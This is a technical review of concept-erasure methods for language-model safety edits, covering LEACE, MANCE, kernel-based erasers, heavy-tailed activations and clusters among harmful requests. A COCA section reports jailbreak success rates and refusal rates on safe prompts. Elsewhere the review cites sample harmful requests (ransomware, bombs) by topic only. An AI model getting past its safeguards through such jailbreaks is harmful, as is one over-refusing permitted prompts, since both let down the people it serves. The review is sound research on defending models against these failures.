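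Another table in the paper lists Obliviator as within the limit in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them. But the setting-by-setting results include figures for it in many more settings, so 13 is more likely the number of settings where its leakage is at chance. On text, Obliviator therefore probably does moderately well in almost all settings, rather than perfectly in a few easy ones.

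The comparison also favours methods that work in steps. For each one, Avitan and colleagues reported the step with the least leakage within the limit, as measured on the test examples. They could choose among 60 rounds of MANCE but had only one LEACE result. With 2,400 test examples, the sampling error of one accuracy figure is about one point, so choosing the luckiest step could hide a couple of points of leakage, but it could not account for a difference of 18 points.

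### What the two-direction projection removes

After LEACE has made the class means equal, the projection starts from the difference between the class covariances:

ΔΣ = Σ₁ − Σ₀

Avitan and colleagues take the two eigenvectors of ΔΣ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and delete the components along them from every vector. Unlike QLEACE, the projection can be applied without labels once it has been fitted.

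However, it matches the covariances only in part. The largest model has 5,376 dimensions, and the classes can still have different variances in nearly all of them. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same mean, and the toxic class has 1.2 times the standard deviation of the neutral class in each of 100 independent directions. The best classifier is right about 90% of the time, both before and after we delete any two of these directions. All the remaining leakage in this example comes from covariances, because both classes are Gaussian and so have no clusters or heavy tails.

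So we can't read the 8.9 points as the amount of a concept that means and covariances don't capture. Avitan and colleagues argue that the later eigenvectors mostly describe noise, and that deleting three or more does not lower leakage and starts to harm the control concept. But the table they cite for this compares methods, not numbers of eigenvectors.

The drop from 18.6 to 8.9 could also come from covariance, higher-order structure, or both, because deleting a direction removes every difference between the classes along it, including differences in skew or in the number of clusters. The drop does show that about half of the leakage after LEACE depended on two directions out of hundreds or thousands. To separate covariance from higher-order structure, someone would have to match the full covariances, preferably with an edit that does not use the labels, and then train a new probe.

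### Differences between concepts

The results in each average differ widely. The next table reports MANCE++ results with a loss of up to five points allowed on the control concept.

| Concept | LEACE | LEACE and two-direction projection | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 13.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gender | 20.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 22.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |

Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. This is true of methods that delete several directions, but not of LEACE, which brought the probe down to chance on all three sizes of Qwen2.5 but left it 37 points above chance on Mistral 7B. INLP left it only 0.3 points above chance there, no worse than far more elaborate methods. INLP and the two-direction projection are both linear maps, but they can remove information that only a nonlinear probe can read, provided that the information lies in a few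 directions.

Gender was the hardest concept to remove without damaging other information, probably because it correlates with profession, the control concept. When MANCE++ could lower profession accuracy by at most one point, it reached chance on gender for 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of five points, it reached chance on 12. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, gender leakage was 21.5 points at the one-point limit, 0.8 at three points and zero at five. Obliviator did not reach chance on gender for any model at the one-point or the five-point limit.

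For safety, the results depended on the model more than the average suggests. The two-direction projection lowered leakage from 24.9 points to zero on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 32.7 to 31.0 on Llama 3.2 3B. A developer who tested it only on Qwen would greatly overestimate how well it works on Llama.

### How far to trust a probe at chance

One result for gender shows that a probe can miss remaining information. On Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the share of the more common gender. A new probe scored 60.6% after the two-direction projection was also applied. The projection applies the same map to every vector, so it can't have added information about gender.

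Many of the other results at chance also equal the majority share to three decimal places. A probe that gave the majority answer for every example would get this score. The information may be gone in these cases, but a probe that failed to learn could also get this score.

The probe that measures leakage is also weaker than the one that guides MANCE. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the guiding probe has 512 and trains for 800. Testing the edited vectors with several probes, including some larger than the guiding probe, would be more convincing.

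### How MANCE works

MANCE assumes much less about the shape of embeddings than methods that treat them as a single Gaussian. Avitan and colleagues assume that the vectors produced by natural inputs lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They predict that moving a vector along this surface will damage other concepts less than moving it off the surface, if both moves have the same effect on the target concept.

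They don't try to describe the whole surface. For each vector h, MANCE estimates only the part nearby and takes a short step along it:

1. Find neighbours. Look up the unedited vectors closest to h.
2. Estimate the surface. Subtract the neighbours' mean and find the perpendicular directions v₁, …, vᵣ in which the neighbours spread out most. These directions form the tangent basis, a flat approximation to the surface near h. The singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ measure the spread along each of them.
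3. Find out what the probe uses. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the current vectors, and compute the direction g in which its prediction changes fastest at h. Keep only the part of g that lies in the tangent basis, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours spread widely.
4. Take a limited step. Move h along the resulting direction by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

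With g scaled to length 1, the direction in step 3 is

d = σ₁(v₁ᵀg)v₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀg)vᵣ

and if u is d scaled to length 1, the update in step 4 is

h′ = h − λ(hᵀu)u, with λ = min(64, 0.1ρ / |hᵀu|)

where ρ is the average distance from h to its neighbours. MANCE repeats the procedure for 60 rounds. It retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because once the easiest signal is gone, a new probe may find another.

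At λ = 1, the update would delete the component of h along u, as an ordinary projection does, but λ averaged about 29 in the language-model settings. The component is usually so small that the update reverses its sign. How far a vector moves depends on the distance to its neighbours, so at each step vectors in dense regions move a little and isolated vectors move further. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the surface is poor where the natural vectors are sparse or the surface bends sharply. An isolated vector can therefore take the longest step in the least reliable direction, which is a concern for heavy-tailed data.

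The surface has an estimated 34 to 53 dimensions for the sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for the gender data, both well below the dimension of the full space. The local concept direction at individual examples differed from the single global direction by an average of 77 to 83 degrees for sycophancy and 52 to 56 degrees for gender. On this evidence, one global direction represents sycophancy much less accurately than gender. Yet a few global directions were enough to erase sycophancy but not gender, so the angle does not predict which concept will be hard to remove.

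MANCE also works as a second stage after other erasers. At the one-point limit, it reduced mean leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 after IGBP. It is slower than they are. Fitting and applying it to gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B took about eight minutes on a fast GPU, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. It also looks up neighbours for every new input, so a developer must keep the natural vectors available while the model runs.

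### Does staying on the surface prevent damage?

To test their prediction, Avitan and colleagues built a version of MANCE++ that follows the probe's full gradient, without projecting it onto the tangent basis. At the one-point limit, this version had an acceptable step in 20 of the 39 settings, compared with 33 for MANCE++. At the three-point limit, it had an acceptable step in 30 settings, where it left an average of 9.8 points of leakage. MANCE++ left about zero leakage in 37 settings.

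The coverage figures are the clearest evidence on over-removal. In 19 settings, every step of the unrestricted version lowered accuracy on the control concept by more than a point. The unrestricted version damaged the control concept more often than the restricted version did, and it removed less of the target concept.

But the unrestricted version also uses λ = 29.31 for every vector, the average from MANCE++, and drops the limit based on distance to the neighbours. Some vectors may therefore move much too far and others hardly at all. The experiment supports the combination of local directions and local step sizes, but we can't tell from it how much each contributes. Testing a version with the full gradient and the original step limit would separate their effects.

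Experiments on celebrity photographs suggest that much of the damage can come from the global edits that precede MANCE. When the control attributes were those most correlated with the target, MANCE alone stayed within the one-point limit for all 40 attributes and left 4.3 points of leakage. LEACE alone stayed within the limit for 20 attributes, and adding the two-direction projection after it reduced that to 12. MANCE edits iteratively, so it can stop before it exceeds the limit, while a closed-form edit such as LEACE makes its whole change at once.

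Correlated attributes also limit what the full method can do in practice. With unrelated attributes as controls and a loss limit of three points, MANCE++ brought the attribute "male" down to chance. With lipstick, makeup, beards and two other correlated attributes as controls, it left 37.3 points, the same as LEACE, and raising the limit to five points made no difference. Each setting has only 300 test images, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between the two sets of controls is much larger.

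### Matching whole distributions

Instead of matching one moment after another, an edit can try to make the two distributions identical in every respect. This requires a measure of distance that is zero only when they are. Let x and x′ be independent toxic vectors and y and y′ independent neutral ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where k, the kernel, measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²), which falls towards zero as the vectors move apart at a rate set by s. MMD² is positive if vectors tend to be more similar to others of their own class than to those of the other class. People call this the Gaussian kernel, but it does not assume that the data are Gaussian. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so it takes in clusters, tails and every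 other difference in shape.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use this measure to train LEOPARD, an eraser that applies an orthogonal projection chosen to minimise the discrepancy between the classes. The user chooses how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer erases the concept more strongly but also removes more of the other information. They found that LEOPARD works poorly when a concept has a strong linear signal, because a small overall discrepancy does not guarantee equal means. Their better version therefore begins with an orthogonal form of LEACE, much as MANCE++ begins with moment-based edits.

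KRaM, the method compared with LEOPARD, trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class until they no longer reveal the concept. On web biographies, a nonlinear probe identified gender with 99.4% accuracy from the original vectors, against a baseline of 53.5%. LEOPARD reduced this to 55.9% while keeping 150 of the 768 directions, and KRaM reduced it to 56.4%. Although leakage was similar, LEOPARD preserved much more information about profession, which a classifier predicted with 80.0% accuracy from the original vectors, 65.5% after LEOPARD and 51.4% after KRaM.

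By description length, however, gender was somewhat easier to learn after LEOPARD (192 kilobits) than after KRaM (212).

On tweets labelled by dialect, KRaM did better than LEOPARD at both removing dialect and preserving sentiment. The probe's accuracy on dialect fell from 88.0% to 53.7% with KRaM and to 57.2% with LEOPARD, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 73.9% with KRaM and to 70.2% with LEOPARD. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to the limits of a flat projection. If a concept is spread nonlinearly through the space, a projection may have to delete many directions to remove it, along with everything else they contain.

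Another approach uses the kernel to map each vector into a much larger feature space and performs linear erasure there. This often fails to stop nonlinear probes, even though a linear edit in the feature space corresponds to a nonlinear edit of the original vectors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that the edit stops linear predictors in the feature space, but a predictor that is nonlinear in that space can still recover the concept. They note that independence would follow only if the mapped data were approximately Gaussian. LEACE is limited by the same assumption in the original space.

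Obliviator, their method, trains a neural network to produce vectors that are statistically independent of the concept. For n examples, it estimates dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of edited vectors, L contains the similarity between their labels, and H centres K and L. The estimate is large if examples with similar vectors tend to have similar labels. For suitable kernels, the true value is zero only when the vectors and labels are independent, whatever the shape of the data.

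Minimising this alone would let the network map everything to one point, so Akbari and colleagues also reward it for keeping the new vectors dependent on the original ones and, if labels are available, on a task the vectors should still support. They alternate this training with a second step that makes the useful information, but not the concept, easier to see. They work gradually because the goals conflict, and trying to solve the whole problem at once would probably produce a poor compromise.

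The guarantee applies only if the network reaches zero dependence under the true distribution, but it trains on a finite sample. This may be one reason Avitan and colleagues still found leakage after Obliviator, especially for gender. They also point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input. That doesn't matter if the vectors go to a separate hiring classifier, but a language model's next layer can't use a vector of the wrong length.

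### Is perfect nonlinear erasure always destructive?

All these methods lose some useful information. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that this loss is unavoidable in general when the setting is nonlinear, though they accept that an edit can erase a harmful concept without harming useful behaviour in linear settings.

Their theorem assumes that the representation h has finite second moments and is statistically dependent on the concept z. It considers every map r, linear or not, whose output r(h) is independent of z. The cost of the map is its average squared movement,

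J(r) = E[(r(h) − h)ᵀ M (r(h) − h)]

where the fixed matrix M sets how much each direction counts and never makes the cost negative. The project page, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), gives the conclusion in full. Any such map costs more than replacing every vector by the overall mean, unless it is itself constant. Perfect erasure would then never be cheaper than destroying all the information in the representation.

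The proof in the 2025 version assumes that an edited vector independent of the concept must be constant for each value of the concept. If that were right, the rest of the proof would follow, because independence would force the constant to be the same for every value, and the constant with the smallest average squared distance is the mean.

The theorem is false as stated, because the edited vector can be independent of the concept without being constant. Let the first coordinate of h be +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, with the two equally common. Let the second coordinate measure formality, with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes the concept completely and keeps formality intact. When M is the identity, the mean squared change to h is 1, compared with 2 if both coordinates are replaced by their means. LEACE provides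 further counterexamples when one class is a shifted copy of the other, since it usually keeps most of the variation within each class.

The weaker claim that perfect erasure always requires some movement does hold, for linear and nonlinear edits alike. If M gives every direction a positive weight, a map with zero cost leaves almost every vector where it was, so the concept remains. The movement need not harm anything except the target, as the formality example shows. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also presents an eraser that guarantees perfect removal without reducing everything to a constant. It requires representations that take finitely many values, and their distribution can be hard to estimate from a small sample.

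The amount of useful information an edit must destroy depends on how the concepts overlap. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* measures this overlap with the entanglement κ, the fraction of the target concept's activation region that other concepts share. Most of the overlap comes from concepts close to the target. By this measure, erasing a well-isolated concept may destroy little useful information even if the concept's boundary is curved. The results for "male" in the celebrity photographs are consistent with this.

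### Changing the geometry before the edit

Yang, Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, COCA, that does not depend on their theorem. They train the model to represent harmful concepts so that a linear edit can remove them. To do this, they rewrite the responses in the training data so that the model identifies the concept behind a request and judges whether it is harmful before answering or refusing. They expect this reasoning to gather harmful concepts into a linear subspace and to simplify the boundary between harmful and benign requests.

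Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. In plots of representations from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B along their principal components, the boundary between jailbreaks and benign prompts was often curved. This suggests that a flat boundary can't separate them, but one could still exist in the full space, which has thousands of dimensions. A linear probe on the full vectors would be a better test.

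COCA made models harder to jailbreak. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 40.0% with ordinary training data to 16.8% with the rewritten data. The model's refusal rate on 250 safe prompts also fell, from 32.8% to 21.2%. This matters because a model can easily resist attacks by refusing nearly everything, which would be the most visible form of over-removal.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the specific concept in each unsafe example with one generic phrase about violating ethical guidelines. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded more often for every type of jailbreak they tested. The model evidently benefits from learning what is wrong with a particular request. But the rewritten data may help by teaching better refusals, and we can't determine from the lower attack rates how much of the benefit comes from a simpler geometry. One could test this by applying the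 same eraser to models with and without COCA and comparing the leakage and damage.

COCA also gives up the main convenience of a safety edit, because developers have to retrain the model before they can edit it.

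## Heavy tails in model activations

Language models produce extreme activations, some more than a thousand times the typical value, but mostly in a few fixed coordinates and at a few kinds of token. Most published measurements compare the numbers within a vector, but a safety edit depends on how the vectors of one class vary from example to example. The few measurements of that variation suggest mild tails in most layers, with exceptions, and they come mainly from models that don't process text.

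### Excess kurtosis

The usual measure of tail weight is excess kurtosis:

κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here x is a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because of the fourth power, a value ten standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much as a value one standard deviation away. Subtracting 3 makes κ zero for a Gaussian. The Laplace distribution, with density (1/2b) exp(−|x|/b), has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its fourth central moment is 24b⁴ and its variance is 2b², so κ = 24b⁴/(2b²)² − 3 = 3. The largest of 100,000 draws is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean for a Gaussian and 7.9 for a Laplace distribution.

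A single example can determine κ. In the earlier example of 499 prompts near 1 and one at 500, κ is about 495, the maximum for any 500 numbers. Separate clusters can lower κ. A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has κ = −2, the lowest possible value. Because these effects can offset each other, a κ near zero does not prove that a distribution is Gaussian.

Kurtosis affects estimates of the covariance more directly than estimates of the mean. With n independent examples, the standard error of the mean along a fixed direction is σ/√n, regardless of the excess kurtosis κ. The relative standard error of the variance is about √((κ + 2)/n). With 800 examples, that is 5% for a Gaussian, 8% for a Laplace distribution and 20% when κ is 30. The estimated mean can still be very inaccurate, because outliers also increase σ.

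### Inside one vector and across inputs

We can compute kurtosis over the d coordinates of a single vector, or over the values that one coordinate (or one projection) takes across many inputs. The two results can be very different. Class means and covariances describe only variation across inputs.

Suppose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, where the first is always 100 and the others are independent standard Gaussians. The kurtosis κ over the coordinates of a single vector is about 2,060. Across inputs, no coordinate has heavy tails, because the first never changes and the rest are Gaussian. The first coordinate cancels out of the difference in means and adds nothing to the covariance.

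If vectors have independent standard Gaussian entries and one vector in a hundred is multiplied by 10, κ is about zero within any single vector but about 74 across inputs in every direction, including the coordinate axes.

Some researchers pool all the coordinates of many vectors, which makes κ even harder to interpret. If one coordinate in a hundred has ten times the standard deviation of the others, the pooled κ is also about 74, even if the vectors are perfectly Gaussian. The covariance already accounts for this difference in scale, so a large pooled κ may not be a problem for an edit that uses covariances.

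### Measurements from quantisation research

Most tail measurements come from work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. One huge number stretches the scale and leaves few distinct levels for the others. This happens whether or not the number varies between inputs, so quantisation researchers have little reason to separate the two kinds of kurtosis.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, took 1,000 activation samples from each of five Llama models. They found a κ of 87.7 for Llama 2 7B, 59.0 for Llama 2 13B, 245.1 for Llama 2 70B, 44.3 for Llama 3 8B and 37.4 for Llama 3 70B. They don't give the layer or site. Their histograms count coordinates, so the κ values probably pool coordinates too.

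They model the activations as Laplace because the histograms look Laplacian apart from a few outliers. But a Laplace distribution has a κ of only 3, so those outliers must account for nearly all of the measured kurtosis. In a vector of 8,192 numbers, the width of Llama 2 70B, a single coordinate 38 standard deviations from the mean is enough to give a κ of 245.

Their method also makes clear why this kind of kurtosis is a poor guide to safety edits. They multiply the vectors X by a rotation R and compensate in the next weight matrix W, so the layer's output stays the same:

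XWᵀ = (XR)(RᵀWᵀ)

After a rotation, the coordinates are close to Gaussian because each new coordinate mixes thousands of old ones. The model still computes the same function, and the toxic and neutral clouds keep their shapes. Fitting a difference-in-means shift, a projection or LEACE to the rotated vectors gives the rotated version of the original edit, with the same leakage and damage. Since a rotation can bring the coordinates' excess kurtosis close to zero without changing the leakage or damage, that kurtosis can't predict either of them.

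*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports κ separately for each channel, or coordinate, which is closer to the information needed for an edit. The paper compares two designs for attention, the mechanism through which a token takes in information from other tokens. The standard design uses softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, while linear attention does not use softmax. κ stayed below 10 in models with linear attention. It rose above 30 in Qwen2.5, which uses softmax, particularly in the matrices that feed into and out of attention.

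If these values were computed across tokens, which the paper doesn't state explicitly, a κ of 30 would be far from Gaussian. But the highest values come from the attention projections, while most edits act on the residual stream. The values also describe text in general rather than one class of text at one position.

Dong and colleagues also tracked the outliers during training. Between steps 400 and 5,400, the outliers drifted from one coordinate to another. By steps 14,200 to 20,400, they had settled in a small set of "hot channels". A developer could therefore probably list the affected coordinates of a finished model once and check any new concept vector against that list.

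### Massive activations

The most extreme values belong to particular tokens as well as particular coordinates. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, traced them through LLaMA2-7B, counting a value as an outlier if it was more than 1,000 times the mean absolute value. They found outliers at the first token and at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as "." and "_". The outliers go through five stages:

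1. In the second layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, unusually large weights make a few neurons respond extremely strongly to these tokens.
2. Large weights in the block's output matrix send the responses to a few coordinates, including numbers 1415 and 2533.
3. The residual stream carries the values through the middle layers.
4. In each attention layer, other tokens give most of their attention to the outlier tokens, but take little information from them because the vectors they pass on are small.
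5. The final layers add values of the opposite sign, which gradually cancel the outliers.

An and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one. An attention head therefore can't give every token zero weight when it has nothing useful to add, but it can keep its update small by putting most of its weight on a token that passes on almost nothing.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) calls an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. It distinguishes massive activations from channel-wise outliers, which affect many tokens in the same coordinate and first appear when the model normalises its vectors. The table shows the largest massive activation in the early layers of each of five models, averaged over 100 text samples, and the value at the same coordinate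 in the last layer. All of them are at the first token.

| Model | Coordinate | Early layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 | −328 | 250 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −301 | 300 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | 824 |
| GPT-2 | 1591 | −450 | 277 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | 2,688 |

The effect on a concept vector depends on which tokens a developer uses. The first token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so it is the same for every prompt if they all open with the same start marker. An edit fitted to last-token vectors, like the one Singh and colleagues used against toxicity, leaves the first token's vector out of the fit.

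When an edit is fitted to averages over all the tokens of a text, the first token's extreme value makes the average depend on the text's length. In LLaMA3.1-8B, a value of −300 in coordinate 788 at the first token contributes −30 to the average of a 10-token comment but only −3 to that of a 100-token comment. If toxic comments tend to be shorter than neutral ones, the difference in means will point partly along coordinate 788 and reflect length as well as toxicity. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

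Last-token vectors may have a similar problem with punctuation. Suppose only 2% of the comments in a class end with a full stop that carries a massive activation. The affected coordinate then has a κ of about 45 across the class, and the class mean depends on how many such comments the sample contains. This is a guess based on the findings on LLaMA2-7B, but it would be easy to check by looking at the final tokens. The problem shouldn't arise when every prompt ends with the same template marker.

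The effect of removing massive activations is less clear. When Raman and colleagues set them to zero at the output of the feed-forward block, LLaMA3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.9 to more than 21,000, although GPT-2's hardly changed. When they zeroed the extreme values one step earlier in the block, LLaMA3.1-8B's perplexity rose only to 7.1. These results are hard to reconcile because Raman and colleagues also report that the earlier change stops the massive activations from appearing at the output. A developer should at least check perplexity if a concept vector has a large component along a coordinate where massive activations occur.

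### Measurements across inputs

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, examined hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and other models. They describe these vectors as mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. A Gaussian approximation gives them a simple formula for predicting which earlier tokens a model will attend to, so that it can discard the others and save memory. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that vectors entering the attention and feed-forward blocks look Gaussian, while vectors inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution. These findings are mildly reassuring for edits to the residual stream that assume a Gaussian shape.

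However, they show only histograms with a fitted Gaussian curve and report no kurtosis figures or formal tests. Histograms show the tails of a distribution poorly. If one value in 10,000 lies 50 standard deviations from the mean, its bar will be too small to see, but it raises κ from zero to about 400. The Gaussian-looking histograms are therefore compatible with the large kurtosis values in DartQuant.

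Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the kurtosis of each coordinate across inputs, which is the measurement needed for an edit. Sparse autoencoders split a vector into many features that are meant to be interpretable. Simon and colleagues wanted to predict how many of these features would never activate, and their formula assumes that projections of the vectors are Gaussian. It works well when κ is below about 0.3, which they say holds for most of the 454 layers they studied.

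Only five of their 19 models process text (GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT), while the others process images, proteins or DNA. The text models contribute 87 layers, or 19% of the total, so the statement about most layers could be true even if it were false for every text model.

They report kurtosis values for two named models, both protein models. In ESM3, κ was close to zero in the early and late layers and peaked at about 1.4 in the middle. Examples can be quite extreme even when κ is modest. In layer 29, where κ was 1.11, they projected 100,000 vectors onto each of 5,000 random directions, and the largest projection was typically 8.0 standard deviations above the mean. That is about as far as in a Laplace distribution, which has a κ about three times as large.

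Many of the large coordinates that Simon and colleagues found have a high mean and vary little between inputs. To measure this, they divide the length of the mean vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The ratio was about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and below 1 in GPT-2. Such a constant offset is not a heavy tail, and it cancels out of the difference in means. But projection without centring removes the offset's component along the concept direction, which shifts every vector by the same amount.

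Another of their results suggests that text models could have heavier tails than ESM3. When they normalised every vector to the same length, the ratio rose by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 4.3 across those of ModernBERT-Large, but only 1.1 in ESM3. Vector lengths evidently vary much more in the two text models. This can produce heavy tails in every direction at once, as in the example where one vector in a hundred was ten times longer. But much of the variation may come from a few unusual tokens, and an edit fitted at one fixed position would then avoid it.

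### Random directions and the concept direction

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian, even if the data themselves are far from Gaussian. A model's vectors would therefore usually pass a test that projects them onto some random directions and checks whether the results look Gaussian, so passing is only weak evidence that the vectors themselves are Gaussian.

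For a fixed vector h and a random direction w of length 1, the projection wᵀh is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and variance ‖h‖²/d, because it is a sum of many small random terms. Simon and colleagues derive this step for their own formula. If the same w is used for a whole data set and the vectors have roughly equal lengths, their projections all come from the same Gaussian. If most pairs of vectors are also nearly perpendicular, the projections are nearly independent, and their histogram looks like a sample from a single Gaussian.

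For example, each coordinate of a corner of a high-dimensional cube is +1 or −1, which is far from Gaussian. But all the corners are equally far from the centre, and most pairs are nearly perpendicular as seen from there, so the corners' projections onto almost any direction form a bell curve.

A very heavy tail in one direction can disappear in the same way. Suppose a cloud has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, where the first has a κ of 1,000 and the others are Gaussian. Along a direction w, the excess kurtosis is

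κ(w) = 1,000 w₁⁴

and for a random w this averages about 0.0002. Even with 100,000 examples, the sampling error of κ is about 0.015, so no test on a random direction would find the tail. If the concept lies along the first coordinate, however, the edit has to deal with the full κ of 1,000. And a concept direction is never random, since developers choose it precisely because the classes differ along it.

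A heavy tail in random directions is more informative than its absence, because it means that the conditions of the theorem fail. For example, some vectors may lie much further from the mean than others, as probably happens in layer 29 of ESM3. Across layers, Simon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the kurtosis of single coordinates and that of random projections. If the coordinates were independent and had similar variances, the random projections would be almost Gaussian whatever the distribution of each coordinate. So the tails must come largely from something that affects many coordinates together, and a concept direction in such a layer would probably have heavy tails too.

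### Measuring one class at a time

None of these studies measured a harmful or protected class by itself, and results for general text don't establish whether activations for such a class have heavy tails. A class such as threats may be more uniform than text as a whole, or it may contain a few very unusual examples that make up a negligible share of ordinary text.

A direct test would use activations from the layer and token position of the planned edit. It would estimate the difference in means δ and the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which LEACE uses to read the concept, from half of the examples. It would then project the other half onto both directions and report κ and the most extreme values separately for toxic and neutral examples. Using the same examples for both steps would exaggerate the tail, because an outlier pulls the estimated direction towards itself. Random directions would provide a baseline,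 and repeating the test with all vectors scaled to the same length would show whether the tail comes from a few long vectors.

With 400 held-out examples in a class, the sampling error of κ is about 0.24 if the class is Gaussian. A κ of 1 would therefore stand out, but the test would often miss extreme examples rarer than one in 400. Comparing κ between the classes matters as much as either value, because LEACE can still work when both classes share the same heavy tails, but not when only one class has them.

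## Clusters and groups inside a concept

Language models represent differences between kinds of harmful request, such as malware and incitement to violence. It is still unclear whether these kinds form separate clouds of vectors or regions of a single cloud. That probably matters less for a safety edit than whether the concept changes the vectors in the same way for every group of inputs. If it doesn't, an edit fitted to all the groups together can leave the concept readable within each group, or damage one group much more than the others.

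### Kinds of harmful request

Abdullaev and colleagues used k-means to sort the last-token vectors of harmful instructions in Google's Gemma 2 9B into ten clusters. K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that they lie as close as possible to their own cluster's centre. The researchers then read the instructions and labelled each cluster. The sample requests in one cluster are for ransomware, viruses and spam scripts, and those in another are for bombs and chemical weapons.

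However, the clusters partly follow wording. All four sample requests in the cluster for theft and fraud begin with "Outline a", and all four in the cluster for deception begin with "Write a". A request to outline a plan for stealing credit card details is in the theft and fraud cluster, but a request to create a fake online shop that steals them is in a different one. An edit has to deal with clusters whether they follow topic or wording, but those based on wording may not recur when users phrase their requests differently.

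Abdullaev and colleagues also plotted vectors from two other models in two dimensions and coloured them by cluster. K-means assigns clusters by position, so the colours tend to form tidy patches in any data.

Labels that don't come from the clustering itself are better evidence. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout on 10,583 prompts to recognise ten categories of harm from the last-token vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on 982 other prompts. All the prompts were harmful, so the readout could not succeed just by detecting harm. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from the category scores higher than a random prompt from outside it, which is 0.5 at chance. AUROC averaged 0.937 across the categories, compared with 0.497 for a control with shuffled labels, and ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for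 hate.

The ten categories overlap, with 1,505 labels across the 982 test prompts. The average AUROC was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 layers, so much of the signal may come from the prompts' vocabulary rather than from anything the model computes about them in later layers.

Harmful requests may also divide by how the model responds. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied conversations in which an attacker pursues a harmful goal over several turns. In three models, they computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and benign inputs, and a second direction, as a stand-in for refusal, as the difference in means between successful and failed attacks. The two directions were only weakly aligned, so an edit along one would leave most of the other in place.

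We should be careful with this result because a failed attack is not always a refusal, and because Husieva and Alvarez took the two directions from different token positions, which could by itself weaken the alignment. They also compared harmfulness directions from three attack methods and found low to moderate similarity. A direction from one method still detected harm under another moderately well, so the directions probably share some content.

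### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers encountered a similar problem in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method for removing gender bias from these embeddings. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed the component along that direction from every word that is not gendered by definition.

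In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and used k-means to group them into two clusters. The clusters matched gender for 99.9% of the words before the edit and 92.5% after it. Gonen and Goldberg also tested a method that trains embeddings to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop. With that method, the clusters matched gender for 85.6% of the words, compared with 100% for ordinary embeddings.

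Removing one direction from word embeddings leaves most pairs of words about as similar as before. After an edit removes the gender direction, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Gonen and Goldberg chose words from the two extremes of gender and left out the thousands in between, which might fill the gap. Their result therefore does not show that gender divides the vocabulary into two clusters.

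The result also leaves open whether a linear edit could remove the bias. With two clusters, k-means divides the space with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could also get 92.5% right. The means of the two word lists almost certainly still differed, because the edit had removed a direction based on "he" and "she" rather than the difference between those means. LEACE, fitted to the lists, would have made the means equal. A direction estimated from one kind of example can evidently miss the same concept in another kind.

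### Readable categories inside one cloud

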